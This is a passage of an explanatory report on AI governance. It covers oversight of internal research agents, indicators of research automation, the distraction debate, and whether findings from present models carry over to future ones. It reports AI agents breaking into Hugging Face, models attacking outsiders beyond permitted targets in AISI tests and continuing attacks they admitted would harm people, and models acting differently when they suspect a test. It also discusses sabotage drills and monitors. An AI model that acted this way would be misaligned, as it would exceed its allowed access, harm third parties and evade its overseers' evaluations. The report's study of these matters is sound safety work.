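Companies also give internal systems more freedom. Kwon and Casper describe models that comply with any request, change the company's code or start training runs. The public cannot see this work, so internal agents do not attract the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a product on sale does, unless they cause trouble outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

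Both state laws require large developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company with 500 agents working on its next model could call this an experiment if people approved the final results. Another might treat ten agents as extensive use because they controlled a training run.

In Europe, the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that commercial AI development does not qualify. The duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, but an explanatory passage in the Act counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. On this reading, the Act covers most internal research agents. Yet Kwon and Casper also say that officials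 would not get the detailed reports on internal models, because companies must provide those only for models on the market. The two readings are hard to reconcile, and a regulator or a court will have to choose between them.

Assessments can also come too late. Quarterly reports are frequent by the standards of regulation, but in the last three months of Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the efficiency of AI software would double nearly four times. Rules that require a new assessment after each important change could trigger one sooner, but a company can divide a large change into small ones. A system that became 1% more capable on each of 60 working days would improve by about 80% in total, and the company could call every step unimportant.

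Companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and only if they notice, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Hugging Face attack. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential, since employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken the rules. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks, so it might not cover an ordinary engineer who saw an agent tampering with a test.

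OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, and it shows that the gap has practical effects. Its risk procedures cover models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its other policies go beyond what the law requires. If so, much of the scrutiny of its internal systems depends on the policy it was rewriting in August.

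Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A duty could begin when the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive equipment or removes its usual safeguards. This would cover research agents, but officials would again depend on the company for the facts. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it would cover a harmless system that does a huge amount of translation and miss a small agent with permission to change the next model's training.

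### What companies could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. Alan Chan also led the September paper on intelligence explosions, and Joe Kwon co-wrote both *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and the comparison of laws, so the three papers are not independent.

The indicators are meant to show what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap. AI agents leave detailed logs and free researchers to check results, but they also produce more work to check. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence about safety by itself.

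Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect four of the indicators in confidence:

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Mistakes by AI would have larger effects | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Research needs more oversight | Better monitoring also finds more attempts |
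| Share of computing power that runs AI for internal work | AI is doing more of the research | Newer models may use more power for the same task |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | AI is replacing staff | The company may simply be running larger experiments |

The indicators are more useful together. Suppose a company records 10 sabotage attempts by AI systems in one year and 18 the next. Another of the 14 indicators comes from drills in which the company tells an AI system to attempt sabotage. If its monitors caught 50% of the drills in the first year and 90% in the second, there were probably about 20 real attempts in both years, and the monitors caught more of them in the second. This estimate works only if real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which may not be true if the system is trying to hide them.

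Some indicators would change too late to serve as a warning. The number of researchers a company employs, for example, could stay high or even rise until shortly before full automation, because as AI takes over some tasks, people become more valuable while the remaining tasks still require them.

Cost is not a strong objection to most of the list. Companies already know how many researchers they employ and what they spend on chips, and a staff survey is cheap. Tracing every defect to the AI or person who caused it, and to the reviewer who missed it, would take much more work. Using software that watches researchers' screens to record how they spend their time would also take much more work, and the researchers might reasonably resent being watched.

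Secrecy is a more serious problem, because some figures would reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could receive totals for the whole industry. But a total could hide the case that matters most. If AI did 10% of the research at each of four companies and 60% at a fifth, the average would be only 20%. Confidential figures for each company would show the outlier, but officials would have to protect those figures from leaks and theft.

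Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on research automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. None of the figures measures whether staff still understand the research. Companies can't use defect counts to decide whether to let AI do a piece of work, because people find the defects only after the work is done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes standard indicators, such as the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, but does not specify the minimum set that companies should have to report.

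### Outsiders inside the companies

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure. They want policymakers to consider standard reports to governments and independent auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI contributes, how quickly algorithms improve, how a company decides to use its research agents more widely, and where those agents influence major decisions.

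If officials receive only reports, they have to rely on what the company writes. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that accredited auditors or government bodies could evaluate AI systems before internal use, or work inside the companies permanently. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants, and Kwon and Casper say these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. An auditor inside an AI company could similarly check whether a monitor was running, which officials could not confirm from a quarterly summary.

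Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The pledges go further than the short visits outside investigators have had so far. But a company that invites its evaluators can also limit what they see or end the arrangement. A law guaranteeing their access and their right to report to officials would strengthen their position.

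Auditors might also become too close to the companies they examine, because they would work beside the same engineers for months and might hope for another contract or a job. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers partly address this by excluding groups whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. Anthropic also admits that there are no well-established organisations for such reviews. Until there are, companies and governments will have to choose from a small number of experts, many of whom need the companies' cooperation to do any research. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

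Outside access also creates security risks, since a company's best internal model is a valuable target for spies. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators handle secrets of similar commercial value. To do the same for AI, officials would need secure buildings and technical staff. To limit the expense, Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules only to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or exceed a set level of ability.

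### Who could order a stop?

An auditor who finds a danger needs someone with the power to act on it. Kwon and Casper list possible penalties for companies that break the rules, including fines proportional to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company's internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead officials. The ban would have little immediate effect on a company that wanted to keep its best model for its own research.

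Chan and colleagues consider more direct powers. Governments could allow development to continue only if monitoring is adequate, or limit how fast capabilities rise. Officials, data centre operators and AI companies could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. A targeted pause would be less disruptive than the general slowdowns some people propose, because a company could halt a suspicious group of research agents while keeping its customers' services running. Dangerous tests could take place on computers with no outside connection, provided that someone checked they were isolated, which Anthropic and its partner failed to do in their cyber tests.

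They also recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, sudden unemployment or a conflict between states, along with exercises that simulate an intelligence explosion. Each plan would have to specify who receives a warning, who can order a pause and who informs other countries. The early warning that went astray at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack is a reason to decide soon who receives warnings.

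A government could abuse these powers to favour one developer, or to demand secret data from a company that had criticised it. To make this harder, a law could apply the same published thresholds to every company, require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger, and let a court review any pause within days. But court review takes time, which would be scarce in an intelligence explosion, and a fixed threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic could correct its threshold within months, but a legislature would probably take longer.

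## Do singularity warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics think talk of superintelligence takes public attention, money and law-making away from people whom AI harms today, and flatters the companies that issue the warnings. Governments with few AI experts face a similar trade-off, because experts assigned to watch for an intelligence explosion cannot also examine the software that screens job applicants.

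### The critics' case

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including the heads of AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which described the warnings as "a magician's sleight of hand". The philosopher Huw Price quotes this description in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), where he attacks the editorial.

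Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main criticisms in the editorial. The first is that the doomsday story encourages nations to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that the story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

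Other academics made similar complaints. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had written in May that the risks of AI "are real and here now". Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people overestimate the danger of an armed AI wiping out humanity and greatly underestimate the effects of algorithms already in use, such as lost privacy, deepfakes and social scoring. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) uses the historian David Brock's term "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with present suffering. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that such worries spread because thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, which does not make them the greatest risk.

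The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists treated people in the industry as the natural experts. It argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers both proclaim the technology's awesome power, while the linguist Emily Bender and other critics struggle to be heard.

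Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument. It advises policymakers and researchers to devote "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, but accepts that they must eventually deal with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Part of its reasoning was that, in July 2025, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary technician. Anthropic's 2026 figures on automated research, though self-reported, have made that claim out of date, but the point that some people need help now does not depend on it.

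The critics claim that warnings might reduce public concern about present harms, divert money and law-making, and serve the interests of AI companies. These three claims need different evidence, because a company could benefit from a warning that distracts nobody, and lawmakers could lose interest in discrimination while the public still cared about it.

### An experiment on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

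One group in each experiment read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment asked about all three.

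The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A dagger (†) marks the effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level, that many tests would be expected to produce about three or four false positives even if none of the effects were real.

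| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | Not asked | +0.25† |
| The same (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | Not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

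The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. An increase of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top of a five-point scale. Most of the last four rows show small increases, whereas they should show falls if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capabilities.

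The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. The critics' claim predicts such a fall, and the result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect on public opinion unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that defends concern about existential risk, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also notes that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom", so any bias of hers probably ran against the result. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

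Extinction warnings may be too weak to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign organisations, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They find that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. But they wrote before the uproar over Coxon's resignation, and five headlines in a survey are much less exposure than weeks of news coverage.

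Public concern also differs from policy attention in having no fixed total. A voter can rate both superintelligence and biased hiring software at nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends 12 of its 20 hearing days on superintelligence has only eight left for everything else. The participants were members of the public, so their answers cannot show how legislators, editors or charitable foundations divide limited time and money.

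### Money and laws

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that warnings affect investment or law-making. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. That money paid for building AI, so the increase doesn't show how funding changed for people who study discrimination or fraud. They also cite a 2023 analysis, which found that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

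Singularity warnings could divert money from work on present harms even if funding for that work holds steady or grows. Suppose its funding rose from $10 million to $12 million but would have reached $15 million without the warnings. The warnings would then have cost the field $3 million. To detect such a loss, researchers could compare funding for present harms at foundations that took up existential risk with funding at similar foundations that did not.

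Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others warn of extinction. However, one of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

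Later events fit the critics' claim better. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software but not those for general-purpose models. But the postponement could have other causes, such as a wish to save companies money, and nobody has shown that warnings about superintelligence caused it.

The 2025 Paris AI summit offers a possible test. Brookings says policymakers there moved away from existential risk, after international meetings in 2023 and 2024 had focused on AI safety. If the warnings had been drawing attention away from present harms, work on those harms should have increased afterwards. Brookings does not report whether it did.

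Attention then returned to the risk of extinction. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that reining in the leading AI companies must be the "top priority in Congress", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That would put the issue ahead of Congress's other work, but her statement doesn't show that Congress dropped or delayed any other bill.

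### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

AI companies could profit from warnings about their own products, because technology that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that companies promising extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern them. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which oversight serves the industry it should control. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes a warning that suits executives especially well, in which their rivals' superintelligence will destroy humanity but their own will save it. For example, Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, but now says people can trust his company, xAI, to develop superintelligence.

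Yampolskiy argues, by contrast, that people whose income depends on AI have a reason to deny its risks, because a company that admits its product is dangerous invites lawsuits, safety costs and perhaps a ban. Both sides use the tobacco industry as an example. ITWeb cites its efforts to weaken public health rules, while Yampolskiy points out that tobacco companies spent years assuring the public that cigarettes were safe rather than warning of the danger. Investors also differ in their views. Peter Thiel, who has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies, was among the first to say that regulation driven by fear could do more harm than good.

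Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They take this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could welcome vague warnings about the future while suppressing specific ones about its own products, a combination that critics would find especially suspicious.

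One way to judge a warning is by what the person or company behind it gives up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the September 2026 accord on self-regulation, which nobody can enforce.

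*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if executives really believe existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand control to governments. Anthropic's argument about careless competitors may be a sound reply, but it also lets the company keep doing what it wants.

The evidence on motives is therefore mixed, and a company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true, since it may profit from describing a real danger. Its financial interest is still a good reason to ask for evidence from outsiders and to distrust any remedy that leaves the company in charge of its own oversight.

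### Lasting harms and accumulating harms

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and future catastrophe. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" confuse the capabilities of AI with its impacts, and also with how certain and how extreme those impacts are. Someone may study today's algorithms because their effects are certain, or because the injustice they cause could last for generations.

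The labels also lead people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

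Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects ordinary harms to catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, concerns an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Her accumulative hypothesis, which requires no singularity, is that many smaller harms could weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major effect.

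Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, badly secured household devices have given attackers a way in, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyber attack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars because states cannot coordinate a response.

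Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment and gives no probabilities. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can absorb a severe shock and recover.

How much damage builds up depends largely on how well society repairs it. Suppose that each year AI does ten units of damage to public institutions and people repair a fifth of the existing damage. The total levels off at about 50 units. If they repair only a twentieth, it climbs towards 200. Kasirzadeh expects the ability to recover to weaken as harms interact, but she leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Until someone can estimate it, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, which makes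 the idea hard to use for setting priorities.

### What would change in the analysis of a benefits system?

A hypothetical agency uses AI to stop benefit payments it suspects are fraudulent. Of its 200,000 claimants, 2% are cheating. The system catches 80% of the cheats but also wrongly flags 3% of honest claimants. It stops payments to 3,200 cheats and 5,880 honest people, so nearly two-thirds of those who lose their payments are honest.

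The critics are right that an analyst who cared only about an intelligence explosion would miss a serious harm. That analyst would ask whether the system could help to build better AI, find that it could not, and look no further. An analyst who asked Kaplan and Garrick's three questions would find that about 3% of all claimants wrongly lose income each year.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions would extend the analysis to harms that could outlast the system, even though its AI is not advanced. The agency would check whether people whose payments were restored had fallen into debt or lost their homes in the meantime. It would also check how its records are used. If it trains the next version of the system on past decisions and treats every stopped claim as fraud, the training data will wrongly label 5,880 honest people a year as fraudsters, and the system may learn to suspect others like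 them.

Under Kasirzadeh's account, an analyst would also check whether banks and landlords see the fraud flag, and whether other agencies use the same model, in which case a family could lose several kinds of support at once because of one error. The analyst would also examine the agency's ability to correct mistakes. If every honest claimant who is flagged appeals, the agency gets 490 valid appeals a month. If its staff can handle only 400, the backlog grows by 90 a month and passes 1,000 within a year. A recession that doubled the number of claims would make the backlog grow by 580 a month, just when more people depended on the payments.

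### The conflict that remains

Both approaches give analysts more to examine, which does not help a government that already has too few analysts. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge a tension between working on extreme dangers and working on well-understood ones, and suspect that this tension causes much of the disagreement.

Suppose a government can hire one more inspector, to work at either a benefits agency or an AI company. At the agency, the inspector would spare 300 people a year from wrongly losing their income. At the company, the inspector would reduce by one in a billion the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, which saves eight lives on average. Many people would choose the company. If the reduction were only one in 100 billion, the average would be 0.08 lives, and most would probably choose the agency. These reductions differ by a factor of 100, and nobody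 can estimate them that precisely. People may also disagree for moral reasons, because some think we owe more to the worst off, or to people alive now, than the average number of lives saved reflects.

Price's rule for such cases, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we must take it seriously. He recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. The rule is a good answer to *Nature*'s demand that people stop talking about extinction. But we can't use it to decide how many inspectors to send where, and Price accepts that limited time and money force choices.

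More money would not remove every conflict, because a safeguard against one danger can increase another. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control, like that of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many separate bodies that watch different parts of society. She proposes combining the two approaches. But New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Surveillance and lost rights are among the harms that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's scenario. For example, officials who could monitor all the work done in large data centres might find a hidden AI research project, but they could also see what journalists and opposition parties were asking AI systems to do.

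## Can studying today's systems tell us about far more capable ones?

If a singularity breaks with the past as sharply as Vinge claimed, findings about today's AI systems may not apply after it. Eden supports a similar view by quoting Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, who wrote that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" let humans surpass the other apes. Nobody could have predicted nuclear reactors from even the most careful study of chimpanzees, and we might learn as little about a superintelligence by studying today's coding agents.

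The objection applies only when analysts extend findings to later systems. Those findings can stop holding well before any singularity, so researchers already have some evidence about when that happens.

### New abilities, new hazards

A system may be safe only because it isn't yet able to cause harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for AISI in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target that earlier attempts had failed to break into. The researchers counted how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders, such as volunteers who maintain public software.

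| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
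| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |

GPT-5.5 made no attempts in 500 runs, so an analyst could be 95% confident that its true rate in these exercises was below about 0.6%. That finding was sound, but it poorly predicted how the next two OpenAI models would behave. GPT-5.5's reasons for holding back were more predictive. It mostly gave up because it met or expected practical obstacles, and a more capable model can overcome more of those.

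More capable systems are not always more dangerous. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, so an analyst who extended the trend from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have overestimated how much the later models would attack.

### Systems that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues do not know whether the newer Claude models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's written reasoning included the possibility that the exercise was a test of its behaviour. The newer Claude models' reasoning included it much more often.

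Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had met the same problem in a September 2025 study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. Its rate of covert actions then fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 settings, that differed from its training.

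But the models often wrote that someone might be testing them, so the researchers intervened in this reasoning to see whether it affected what the models did. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing it can increase them. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test, but nobody knows how much.

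A system that behaves better when it suspects a test could misbehave far more often in use than in testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real work, it misbehaves in 1.9% of cases in testing and 9.1% in use.

AI models appear to be getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 records of AI work from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use record, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The style of the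 AI that produced the real-use records also affected the ratings, so the scores may partly reflect which AI wrote the records.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they act on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion did not systematically change the outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be right, decided that it was probably expected to pour it, and did so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise finds only weak links between detecting a test, behaving differently and responding to researchers' attempts to control the effect.

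Analysts cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversation by the internal activity of each of the six open models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's behaviour because the model too often talked about being tested.

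Recognising a test can make a system look worse as well as better. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes its victims are imaginary may attack more freely, so Astra's 32% could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because models also mistake real work for a simulation. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that its models suspected a simulation.

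More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated the software in which Anthropic's coding agent works and gave models tasks based on AISI's own use of the agent. When shown one simulated record and one real one, the most accurate model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models still recognised the tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They have good reason to suspect that such a task is a test while companies seldom assign this kind of work. If companies make it routine, the same suspicion should arise in real use, which would make the tests more representative.

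### Tests without enough difficult tasks

A test cannot measure abilities beyond its hardest tasks. If one system solves 99 of 100 tasks and its successor solves all 100, the successor could be slightly or vastly better. METR's tests have already reached this limit, at a time horizon of 16 hours.

Testing AI systems on harder tasks is expensive because people must do the tasks first to establish how long they take. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, and has three people attempt each one. That is 60 months of work, or five years. If time horizons double every four months, the evaluator will need tasks four times as long after eight months, and timing people on those would take 20 years of work. Evaluators could save money by estimating the times instead, but the measurements would then depend on the estimates.

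Someone must also judge the results. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run their simulations and classify what the models did, although Opus 5 was one of the eight models being tested. People can check a sample of its judgements, but that would be much harder if the system being tested were far better at computer security than they or the AI judge were.

### Assessments that go out of date

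If time horizons double every d months, an assessment that is t months old describes a system with this fraction of the present horizon:

2^(−t/d)

If the horizon doubles every four months and assessments are yearly, the last system assessed will have 2^(−12/4), or one eighth, of the current best system's horizon by the time the next assessment is due. For example, an assessment that found a horizon of 16 hours would still be the latest available when the company's best system could handle tasks of 128 hours. The table gives this fraction for other assessment intervals and for the slower and faster doubling rates that Chan and colleagues report.

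| Age of the assessment | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 6% |

Writing and checking a report also takes time. METR's Frontier Risk Report had a delay of about two months. With that delay and a horizon that doubles every four months, analysts would have to repeat the assessment and publish a new report every two months to keep the latest published figure from falling below half the current horizon. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink. If it fell to one month, the figure in a report that took two months to produce would be only a quarter of the current horizon when the report was published.

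Some findings about today's systems will stay true longer than others. If a company's monitor and filter run on the same server, that weakness will remain however capable the AI becomes, until an engineer moves one of them. But an estimate that an agent cannot get past the filter may be wrong as soon as the company installs a new model.

### What might carry over

People who think present analysis can still inform decisions about future systems have four main replies, each of which depends on an assumption.

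| Reply | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Progress will stay gradual enough to learn from | Companies build intermediate systems, and people study them before the next step |
| Some failures recur from one generation to the next | The cause of the failure stays in place |
| Early indicators can trigger stricter rules | The indicator moves before the danger arrives, and someone acts on it |
| A safety case can limit how a system is used | The limits hold even against a more capable system |

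Gradual progress would make extrapolation safer because each system would resemble the one before. Chaisson's view that superintelligence would be one more step in a long series supports the idea of gradual progress, but his series covers billions of years, and a step that is gradual on that scale can still be too fast for regulators to respond to. The AISI results also show that behaviour can change sharply between neighbouring models. Companies could test how well findings carry over to new models by publishing a forecast of each model's behaviour before testing it, then comparing the forecast with the results.

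There is better evidence that failures recur. Järviniemi and colleagues gave seven models a summary of an attack already in progress, with varying amounts of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Six of the models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack even when, asked separately about the same circumstances, they said it would harm someone. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. Mythos 5, the most persistent model, continued in all 25 runs with the most evidence, and in three of 25 when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

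Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the common cause is training, which rewards models for completing tasks and so favours reasoning that excuses whatever gets them done. They call their evidence for this indirect. If they are right, the failure should persist as long as companies train models this way, and analysts should look for it in each new system. Companies already use earlier models to predict how new ones will behave. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lists "experience with prior models" among the grounds for its expectations. Such experience is a good guide to which known faults to check for, but a weaker reason to expect no new ones, since earlier models may have lacked the ability to show them.

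Early indicators, such as the triggers in the automatic rules that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed, avoid the need to predict what a future system will do. But a trigger must allow for delay. Suppose a government wants strict safeguards in place before time horizons reach 100 hours. If it measures horizons every six months and needs two more months to apply the safeguards, the delay could be eight months. If horizons double every four months, they could quadruple in that time. The government would therefore have to set the trigger at 25 hours, which is already above METR's limit for reliable measurement.

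A safety case can also avoid predicting what a system will do. A company could argue that an AI system is safe whatever it tries, because it runs on a computer with no outside connection and a person approves every change it proposes. This works best when engineers can verify the limits without understanding the AI, as when they check that a cable is disconnected rather than what the system intends. But an isolated system that does AI research is useful only if people use its results, and a more capable system might produce a flawed training method that its reviewers approve. The company would also have to keep the limits after it became profitable to remove them.

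These replies are fairly convincing for the next generation or two of systems, when training methods and the people checking the work may not have changed much. They are much weaker for a superintelligence, because all four assumptions could fail together if progress became very fast.

### Stopping

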